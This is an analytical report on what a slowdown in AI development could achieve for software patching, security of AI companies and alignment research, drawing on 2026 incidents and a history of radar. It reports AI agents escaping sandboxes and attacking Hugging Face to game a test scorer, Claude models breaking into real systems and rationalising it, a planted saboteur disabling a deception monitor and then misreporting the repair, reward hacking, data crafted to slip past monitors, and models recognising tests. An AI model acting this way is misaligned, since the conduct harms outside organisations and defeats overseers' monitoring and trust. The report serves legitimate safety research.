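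Companies that own their code and pay people to fix it have made repairs much faster. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). So progress in open-source software is probably slow more because too few people are responsible for the code than because the repairs are difficult. The $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) could pay 175 developers for a year at $200,000 each. That is a large sum for small projects, though a tiny fraction of what Y2K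 cost.

Once a patch exists, users have to test and install it. Organisations typically take three months to patch even flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to a study by the credit-rating company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine covered in October 2026. Some of that delay is negligence, but some is caution, because a patch can break the system it is supposed to protect. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the start of 2000.

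On 13 November 2026, a computer failure disrupted 17 US air traffic centres and forced airlines to cancel about 12,462 flights. *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the White House blamed this and other outages on separate patching and upgrade failures. Security officials told Congress much the same (DiMolfetta, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, 2026). An emergency programme that told every operator to install every patch at once could cause more outages like these.

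Old equipment is the slowest to fix. Geller (2026), in *What the hell is going on?*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing computers that were not designed for modern threats. A factory or water plant may run on a 20-year-old controller whose maker has closed or no longer issues patches, and staff may be able to switch it off only during a planned shutdown. Y2K teams dealt with similar controllers, which had proprietary software and often no documentation, but they had to find only one kind of fault, while a security team has to consider many.

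### What 12 and 24 months could achieve

The six tests for whether a crash programme can speed up a task give different answers for writing patches and for installing them.

| Test | Y2K repairs | Writing patches | Installing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aim? | Yes, correct dates | Yes, once someone confirms the flaw | Yes, if owners know what they run |
| Quick check? | Yes, move the clock forward | Usually, repeat the attack | Slower, because other systems may break |
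| Divisible? | Mostly, except for shared data | Across projects, less within a small one | Yes, across owners |
| Fixed waits? | Few | Few | Planned shutdowns, delivery of new equipment |
| People and tools? | Scarce, until automated tools improved | Good tools, too few maintainers | Few experts in old equipment |
| Outsiders needed? | Suppliers and trading partners | Sometimes, to review the change | Every owner |

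Money would help most with writing patches. To clear the existing Glasswing reports in a year, maintainers would have to patch about 370 flaws a month, which is nearly four times the recent rate. Over two years, they would have to patch about 185 a month. Either pace seems possible if companies pay people who already know the code and someone checks reports before sending them. New staff would need time to learn each project, as Brooks warned.

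Installing fixes depends more on authority. CISA could give federal agencies six days to deal with the Log4j vulnerability, but it could not order a private water company to do so. Auditors, insurers and large customers can sometimes require fixes that a government cannot. Auditors did so before 2000, and Visa prepared to fine banks whose card machines were not ready.

With that kind of money and authority, 12 months would probably be enough to:

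- check the flaws that AI models have already found in the most widely used open-source software, and patch the serious ones
- list the software and equipment that power, water, finance and hospital systems depend on
- switch most ordinary computers and cloud services to automatic updates, released in stages so that a bad patch reaches few machines
- take old industrial equipment off the internet, or put a protective device in front of it
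- practise running essential services by hand

The federal Y2K figures and the fall in the share of machines with the Log4j flaw suggest that a year of repairs brings large but incomplete gains. A second year would let operators reach equipment they can work on only during long shutdowns. American nuclear reactors, for example, stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months. Operators could also replace some controllers that nobody can patch, and test whether banks, telephone networks and power companies can recover together from a failure.

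Developers could also use the second year to remove whole types of flaw. Around two thirds of the Glasswing flaws with a published catalogue number are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space reserved for it. Newer programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Rewriting the riskiest components in such a language, with AI models doing much of the drafting, would protect them against memory errors that nobody has found yet. Two years would not be enough to rewrite everything, and each rewrite would need careful testing because it could introduce other faults.

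### Better tools for attackers

The programmers who fixed the Y2K bug faced no adversary. *Y2K*, an essay that treats the repairs as a model for preventing an AI catastrophe, notes that they could fix problems steadily without new variants of the bug undoing their work. Attackers do adapt, and AI models that find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

Patches can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a patch into an attack, and owners take 90 days to install the patch. Attackers then have 60 days to attack unpatched systems. If a better AI model cuts their preparation to one day, they have 89 days. If owners then halved their installation time to 45 days, attackers would have 44 days, fewer than the original 60. Finding more flaws would not change these numbers.

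Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to cut the period before it discloses high-severity and critical flaws to 30 days. A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers, and it makes sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws anyway. But maintainers who miss the deadline could leave users with a publicly known, unpatched flaw.

So far attackers have used few of the new flaws. VulnCheck has linked 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. The share of all recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It may also be that attackers already had more flaws than they could use and too few skilled people to carry out the break-ins. AI agents that can do that work would remove the shortage, and past exploitation rates would be a poor guide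 to future ones.

A slowdown would help defenders by keeping the best attack tools from improving during repairs. At full speed, each new model may find flaws that the last one missed, so the list of flaws to fix keeps growing. If models stopped improving, defenders could work through the flaws that current models can find. They would lose the better tools a new model would provide, but they already have more bug reports than they can handle. Under the customer-only pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, they could also keep using current models to search for flaws and write patches.

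That assumes the list is finite. Anthropic's ledger offers weak evidence that it is. About 1,650 of its 7,349 entries are duplicates, nearly all marked as such since September. If a model keeps finding the same flaws, there may not be many more that it can find. But duplicates can also appear because one flaw shows up in several ways. And developers add new code every day, which they would have to scan before release to stop the list from growing again.

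A serious objection to a slowdown is that it would delay more capable models, which might check reports, write patches and test them well enough to clear the queue for maintainers. That would be worth more than an extra year of human work. This is plausible for software that updates itself, but much less so for a 20-year-old controller in a water plant, where someone still has to buy a replacement, wait for a shutdown and install it.

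While the best models were frozen, criminals and hostile states would keep gaining abilities that only a few companies have today, as cheaper and openly available models caught up. That would use up the head start that defenders get from restricted programmes such as Glasswing. When the slowdown ended, new models would also start finding flaws that current ones cannot. Companies could reduce this risk by giving defenders each new model some months before its general release, but this would do little for owners who still took three months to install a patch.

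## Securing AI companies and their tests

AI companies need to protect their newest models during a slowdown, because a rival that stole one could wipe out the lead that the slowdown depends on. Suppose a company slows down because it has a nine-month lead. A rival that copied its newest model's weights might need only a few weeks to get the model running, and could then use it in its own research while the company was still holding back.

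### What a rival could take

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on the weights because they contain the results of the computing power, data and technical improvements that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the work and expense of training. With enough chips and the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, they can run the model without restrictions or monitoring.

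The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about half an hour at one gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second, which would give security staff a much better chance of noticing.

Training methods are harder to protect than model weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. Stolen methods can help a rival train many models, rather than giving it a single model as stolen weights do.

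A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation that requires no break-in. Anthropic tries to make this less useful by summarising the reasoning that customers see. According to the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic describes this defence as "not yet highly robust".

The AI Futures Project points out that a slowdown also hampers rivals who depend on copying. If American companies have less capable models and methods, Chinese companies have less to steal or distil. Copying can help a rival catch up with the leader but not overtake it. This effect is most useful if the slowdown starts before anyone has built a dangerous model. If it starts afterwards, thieves have an extra year or two to try to steal one.

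### RAND's security levels and where companies stand

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security by the attackers that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state intelligence services, in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those services, in their highest-priority operations |

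*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes level 5 attackers as having expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. In 2024, RAND thought that no company could yet keep them out and that companies would need help from national security agencies to do so.

That was still true in 2026. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten controls on access to its weights, such as requiring a second employee to approve each request and allowing only approved devices to connect. The company designed these controls to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It did not expect them to stop state attackers using new techniques, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. These controls come close to level 3 but are weaker against insiders. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

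Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding data centres, some run by providers with weaker security, and AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as companies block distillation and other ways of exploiting their models. If companies also built fewer new systems, a slowdown would ease the pressure from new data centres and better-skilled attackers, but it would not reduce the incentive to steal weights.

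### The 2026 test incidents

The most visible security failures of 2026 happened while companies were testing their own models. To find out how well a model can hack, testers switch off some of its safeguards. So they have to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep it from reaching other systems.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and the internet, but they got around both restrictions through a shared internal service. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined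 the attack.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could cheat. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

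METR's team looked at only about a week of activity and had to use often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. It did not examine OpenAI's response. OpenAI itself described three failures that it could have corrected beforehand:

- It did not give the test models the protections it gives customers' models. In a later experiment, the standard instructions and software for ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.
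- It did not monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI thinks its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, although it has improved them since with the benefit of hindsight.
- Staff noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise what this meant.

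OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to do a quick search of about 141,000 of its own transcripts. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

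One outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions ruled out internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic at first blamed mainly this error, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models misbehaved in such simulations about 30% of the time.

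Anthropic believes that a properly sealed sandbox would have prevented all four incidents. But sealing it would not have made the models less reckless, and some tests need the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave models internet access for a separate test in July. In 10 of 122 runs, the models acted against real targets without permission.

### Repairs that took weeks or months

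Both companies made substantial changes within about five weeks of disclosing their incidents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to security and alignment, and it now requires monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

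Anthropic described its own repairs in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By the end of August it had:

- paused hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under stricter rules
- built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the test and alerts a person
- moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes
- extended monitoring to most other internal use of its agents

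Anthropic also asked partners to keep tests off the internet by default, check the isolation before each test, make sure the task can be solved, and state which systems the model may access.

These repairs left gaps. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Switching off access is quick, but it also prevents any test that needs the live internet.

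Monitoring more activity is also fairly quick, since it mostly takes computing power. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in a category of traffic where it checked only 0.2% of activity. If an agent took 100 dangerous actions, a monitor checking actions at random at that rate would have an 82% chance of seeing none of them. But more coverage is not enough if a model can mislead the monitor. Anthropic found that its new after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning persuaded them that it was in a simulation. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

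Companies also need to check that their safeguards are running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests did not cover its outside feedback workers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access without these filters. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught.

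In April, before these incidents, Anthropic ran a crash programme to improve its general security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and took some researchers off model training. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. The teams reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data, and blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default. But the programme overlooked tests, especially those run by outsiders.

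Sharing incident reports can help companies find such omissions, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, The Decoder reported. None of this needs a slowdown. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that security engineering and automatic shut-offs, like those that halt stock trading, don't need one either.

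### Work that takes years

The times below are rough estimates. The first four draw on what companies did in 2026, while the others depend on construction, manufacturing and organisations outside the AI companies.

| Task | Likely time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Cut test systems off from the internet | Days to weeks | Finding every connection |
| Set rules for reporting and stopping incidents | Weeks | Management decisions |
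| Log and monitor all AI agents | Weeks to months | Computing power and false alarms |
| Limit access to weights | Months | Changing how staff work |
| Move research to isolated networks | One to several years | Rebuilding tools and infrastructure |
| Protect data centres against spies and insiders | Several years | Construction and vetting staff |
| Install trusted hardware throughout | Several years | Designing and making chips |

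Trusted hardware means chips and other equipment that can prove nobody has tampered with them and can keep weights encrypted while a model runs. An AI company cannot get it sooner just by hiring more security engineers, because chip makers have to design, test and manufacture it. Cloud providers own many of the data centres, and governments know most about how foreign intelligence services work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* therefore proposes a national effort.

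Anthropic's project on isolated networks gives some idea of the difficulty. In May 2026, the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years (*Frontier Safety Roadmap*, 2026). By October, it had built small prototypes, identified which systems would take longest to change, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the physical security these networks would also need. The May estimate may therefore have been too pessimistic about part of the work, but moving a whole company onto isolated networks would take much more than building prototypes.

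The crash programme also delayed the project. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on general security. That was probably the right choice, but a four-and-a-half-month delay would take up more than a third of a one-year slowdown. Companies would need to start the longest tasks on the first day and give them staff whom managers could not reassign to emergencies.

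Anthropic aims to finish most of its general security improvements by July 2027, but it thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. A slowdown of about six months might let the company finish those improvements before AI reaches that point. Level 5 security for a whole company would probably take longer than two years. Companies might do better to protect a few research data centres first because models serving customers have to stay online, as RAND notes, which limits how far anyone can isolate them. The customer-only pause would therefore leave companies running their best models on the systems that are hardest to isolate.

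### The cost to safety researchers

Strict security slows safety researchers too. They may have to wait for approvals, work without their usual tools, or skip experiments. OpenAI says its repairs caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and some of its research was still on hold in late August.

Suppose security rules reduce researchers' output by 20% during a 12-month slowdown, and that a theft would end the slowdown six months early. The rules would lose the equivalent of 2.4 months of research. Even if they prevented theft completely, they would save research time overall only if the chance of theft without them was above 40%. If the rules reduced output by only 5%, that threshold would fall to 10%. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, so it understates the value of strict security. The result still depends on the size of the productivity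 loss, which Anthropic built its isolated prototypes largely to measure.

Companies can reduce the loss by giving researchers an interface that lets them run a model but not copy it. RAND points out that most people who use a model's weights do not need to read them in full. Such an interface suits researchers who study a model's behaviour. Interpretability researchers need to see and change what happens inside the model, so their interface would be harder to build and secure.

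METR's investigation is one example of working under such limits. OpenAI let the team read about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, but the team did much of its work on OpenAI's premises and could publish only 30 direct excerpts from that reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the investigators had to return twice, partly because the first sets of transcripts were incomplete.

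## Alignment work on existing models, and the example of wartime radar

Better security limits what a misbehaving model can reach, while alignment work tries to stop the misbehaviour itself. Some alignment work resembles the development of radar in Britain before the Second World War. Scientists already knew the principle behind radar, and the hard part was building a system that an air force could rely on every day.

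### From Daventry to a working chain

In early 1935 the British Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft. His colleague Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft would reflect enough of a radio signal to be detected. They tested this near Daventry on 26 February, using the BBC's powerful short-wave transmitter there. As a bomber flew back and forth, their receiver in a field detected it up to about eight miles away.

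None of the physics was new. Heinrich Hertz had shown in the 1880s that objects reflect radio waves, a German engineer had patented a ship detector in 1904, and British radio scientists were already timing pulses that bounced off the upper atmosphere. After Daventry the engineering moved quickly:

| Date | Months since Daventry | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| June 1935 | 4 | An experimental set detects aircraft about 17 miles away |
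| December 1935 | 10 | The range reaches about 60 miles, and the government plans five stations |
| May 1937 | 27 | The Royal Air Force takes over the first station |
| August 1937 | 30 | Three stations work, and the Treasury agrees to pay for about 20 |
| Spring 1939 | 49 | The chain keeps watch day and night |

A two-year slowdown that began on the day of the Daventry test would have ended three months before the air force got its first radar station. But most of the chain took only about 20 months to build once the Treasury agreed to pay for it.

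Watson-Watt saved time by accepting imperfect designs. He used long radio waves, which engineers could already generate at high power, although shorter ones would have located aircraft more precisely. He advised giving the military the third-best design, because the second-best would come too late and the best would never come.

The radar stations were useful only as part of a larger system. Operators telephoned their readings to a filter room, where staff combined reports from several stations into a single track for each group of aircraft. Plotters moved counters across a large map, which controllers used to direct fighters by radio. Volunteer observers followed raiders inland, because the stations faced the sea. The air force began practising interceptions in 1936, before most of the stations existed, by giving controllers the bombers' positions from other sources.

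Germany's radar sets were in some ways better than Britain's in 1939, but Germany had no comparable network for using them. The British network made mistakes at first. Three days after Britain declared war, a false alarm led Spitfires to shoot down two British Hurricanes, killing one of the pilots.

### The magnetron and the Radiation Laboratory

The chain's transmitters needed masts more than 100 metres tall. Shorter waves would allow a radar set small enough for an aircraft, but nobody could generate them at enough power. On 21 February 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot at the University of Birmingham first ran their cavity magnetron, a copper block with hollows in which circling electrons produce strong radio waves. It produced about 400 watts at a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, and engineers raised its power to around 10 kilowatts within months.

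Britain lacked the factories to exploit the device. In September 1940 a delegation led by the scientist Henry Tizard showed it to the Americans, who set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that autumn. The laboratory had about 30 physicists in December 1940 and nearly 4,000 staff by 1945. It had an experimental set running on a roof by early January 1941 and went on to design about 100 kinds of radar. Production was slower. The US Army ordered the laboratory's best-known anti-aircraft radar in April 1942 and first used it in battle in February 1944.

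The magnetron was harder to plan. The Admiralty was paying the Birmingham physicists to find a strong source of short waves, and most of the group worked on a different device, the klystron. The money paid for several attempts but could not guarantee that any would succeed.

The history of radar suggests that a crash programme helps most in turning a demonstrated principle into a system that people use routinely. Several alignment tasks are at that stage, because researchers have already shown that the basic method works on a small scale. One important difference is that an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas an aircraft does not fly differently because someone is testing the radar.

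### Repairing training tasks that reward cheating

If the scoring of a practice task has a loophole, reinforcement learning rewards the model for exploiting it. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Off Target* (2026), a survey of alignment research by the American think tank CNAS, describes a robotic arm being trained to grasp objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

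Models that learned to exploit loopholes in one kind of task also became more likely to sabotage work, deceive people and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training then made them behave well on prompts like those used in the training, but they still misbehaved on other tasks.

One remedy is to tell the model during training that exploiting loopholes is acceptable. The model still exploits them, but it does not learn to treat this as breaking the rules, so it does not become more inclined to break rules in general. Developers can then forbid cheating in the released model's instructions.

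Developers can remove the cause by repairing the tasks. They can run a model many times on each task, look for cheating among the highest-scoring attempts, and correct the scoring or delete the task. They should also check that each task has a solution, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks.

There is some evidence that this kind of work helps. CNAS notes that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were particularly prone to reward hacking, but that later models from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less. Problems that researchers can already measure may be the easiest to reduce. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that AI agents significantly reduced ten such problems, using better methods than those 28 human researchers produced in up to eight hours each.

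A company could probably check all its existing training tasks within 12 months and stop adding new ones that had not passed the same checks. It could plant known loopholes in some tasks to measure how many faults its reviewers miss. It would spend the second year on tasks that no program can score reliably, such as writing a persuasive analysis, where a model can earn a high score for work that only looks rigorous. The work would be finished when the measured rate of cheating was low, including on tasks unlike those in training.

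### Screening training data

Developers also try to remove examples that teach bad behaviour. Usually another AI model, called a monitor, reads the training data and rejects anything suspicious, such as code with deliberate security holes. Fine-tuning a model on such code (training it further on a small set of examples) can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to work summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), general misbehaviour may be an easier and more stable pattern for a model to learn than misbehaviour in one narrow subject.

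The training data need not look harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists experiments in which harmless or unrelated data had this effect. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether an AI could exploit the weakness. They told a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role play.

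The researchers deliberately made this game one-sided. People who write ordinary training data have not practised against the filter, so the experiment does not show how often such data turns up by accident. The experiment is more relevant to data written by AI models, which Anthropic already uses, because a misaligned model could try to pass its goals on to its successor. To improve the monitor, developers can train a new one on the examples that got through, run the game again, and count how many attempts the attacker now needs.

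Other tools could find problems that the monitors miss. *Follow the Gradient* describes a way to trace bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Each example pushes the model's weights in a certain direction, called a gradient, and the method tests whether insecure code pushes them in a similar direction as the model's later harmful answers would. If the method works reliably, developers could use it to remove the responsible examples.

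Developers also need a better, shared way to measure the damage, because without one they cannot tell which of two screening methods works better. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* shows that models with the same score on a widely used set of questions can misbehave in very different ways. It proposes a benchmark that compares each model with one trained on harmless data, tests it on subjects outside its training, and checks whether it has simply become less capable.

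Within a year, companies could record where all their new training data comes from, screen it with several different monitors, and train a small trial model on each new data set before using that set to train a large model. A trial model may reveal effects that nobody would notice by reading the data, though some effects may appear only in larger models. Reliable tracing would probably take longer. No screen will catch everything, so the realistic aim is to know how much the screens miss and to run later checks to catch what gets through.

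### Auditing models for hidden goals

An alignment audit is a search for goals or habits that do not show in a model's ordinary use. Researchers can test their methods by planting a goal in a model and asking people who don't know the goal to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that rates its answers, including by exploiting that system's errors. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The training data included documents describing the rating system's errors, which made the search easier than it would be for a goal that arose by accident. The result still supports giving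 outside evaluators much more access than customers get.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) then tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extensive knowledge of Anthropic's internal work and trained three copies to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data. One saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the monitor stop checking for deception and reported that the monitor was fixed. Two harmless models served as controls.

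An automated agent tested the five models with about 700 different starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

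The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intentions, but lost it when averaging scores and summarising thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. Losing evidence in this way is a fairly ordinary engineering problem, and a crash programme could probably fix it.

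The experiment was easy in other ways. Five models make a small sample, and guessing at random whether each was a saboteur or harmless would get all five right one time in 32. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing or to recognise an audit. Rarer misbehaviour would also be harder to find. An audit with 2,100 transcripts has an 88% chance of including at least one case if a model misbehaves in one transcript in 1,000, but a 19% chance if it misbehaves in one in 10,000.

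*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, describes a later benchmark of 56 models with a wider range of planted behaviours. Which auditing tool worked best depended heavily on how researchers had trained the model, and the weakest part of the audit was the AI agent that used the tools. Developers may therefore gain more from improving this agent than from adding another detection method.

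A proposal on Anthropic's alignment blog is for companies to run several kinds of audit during training, without waiting for the finished model. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, developers look for the likely cause, return to an earlier version of the model and train it differently. This takes computing power and time, which would be easier to spare during a slowdown.

In the first year, developers could build a shared collection of planted goals, improve how agents summarise their findings, and audit every major model before using it internally. In the second, they could concentrate on models that sabotage work while hiding their intentions, recognise tests, or do slightly worse work than they could. The result would be an audit with a known detection rate for each type of planted goal, though goals that arise naturally in stronger models might not be as easy to find.

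### Making tests realistic

Audits are less useful if models can recognise them. CNAS reports that in some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more, so its normal test results had made it look safer than it was.

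The easiest way to make a test realistic is to start with real work. Treutlein and colleagues took transcripts of people using Anthropic's coding tool and had each model redo a single step, so the test included the untidy details of a real project. A company can use its own employees' work for this, which raises fewer privacy problems than using customers' conversations.

Developers also need to test many versions of each situation. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that models in one study schemed in almost none of the realistic settings, but that adding a single passage to the instructions or changing the tools could raise the rate dramatically. A hundred realistic tests would falsely reassure developers if they all left out the detail that triggers scheming.

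In Anthropic's 2026 security incidents, its models had the opposite problem: they explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Making every test look real would not prevent this. Developers also have to train models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, and check that they do by varying how real the situation appears.

The incidents also showed how much material companies can review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched its 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. Similar searches could reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use.

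A test collection would be good enough if models and human judges could not reliably tell its transcripts from real ones, and if misbehaviour in the tests predicted misbehaviour in use. A year is probably enough to build the first large collection. After that, developers would have to keep replacing tests that models had learned to recognise. Good tests would last longer during a pause if models stopped improving.

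### Interpretability in routine checks

Interpretability could reveal a problem that doesn't show in a model's words and actions. The field has long lacked an agreed unit to study, which is one reason it was unclear whether more researchers would speed up progress.

A language model contains a very large number of neurons, small units that become more or less active as it processes text. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers began training a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity down into simpler "features". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

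In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this detour was mostly unnecessary. He had helped develop the older view. He examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, and treated each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity as separate "poles". By his estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model as interpretable.

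He attributes many of the apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final version would think it combined unrelated things.

Several studies support part of this argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, rather than only at what makes it active. Shone and Dunlap checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled,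 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron added the same word, "John", for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

Other researchers are unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata himself calls his argument a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job.

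Another difficulty is that larger models give researchers more neurons to read, even if each one is readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, found that relatively few neurons matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated one of that paper's tests on 23 open models by switching off the least active neurons until predictions became slightly worse. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each piece of text and the largest needed 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many in total.

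The two sides are partly measuring different things. Knowing what most neurons respond to is much less than knowing how thousands of them together produce a decision. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so an unexplained 2% to 4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles, which might be enough to hide something important. But if neurons are the right unit, researchers can start dividing the work now instead of waiting for a better method, and interpretability would benefit much more from a crash programme.

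Safety teams can already use some of these findings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search, though usually less well than detectors trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead.

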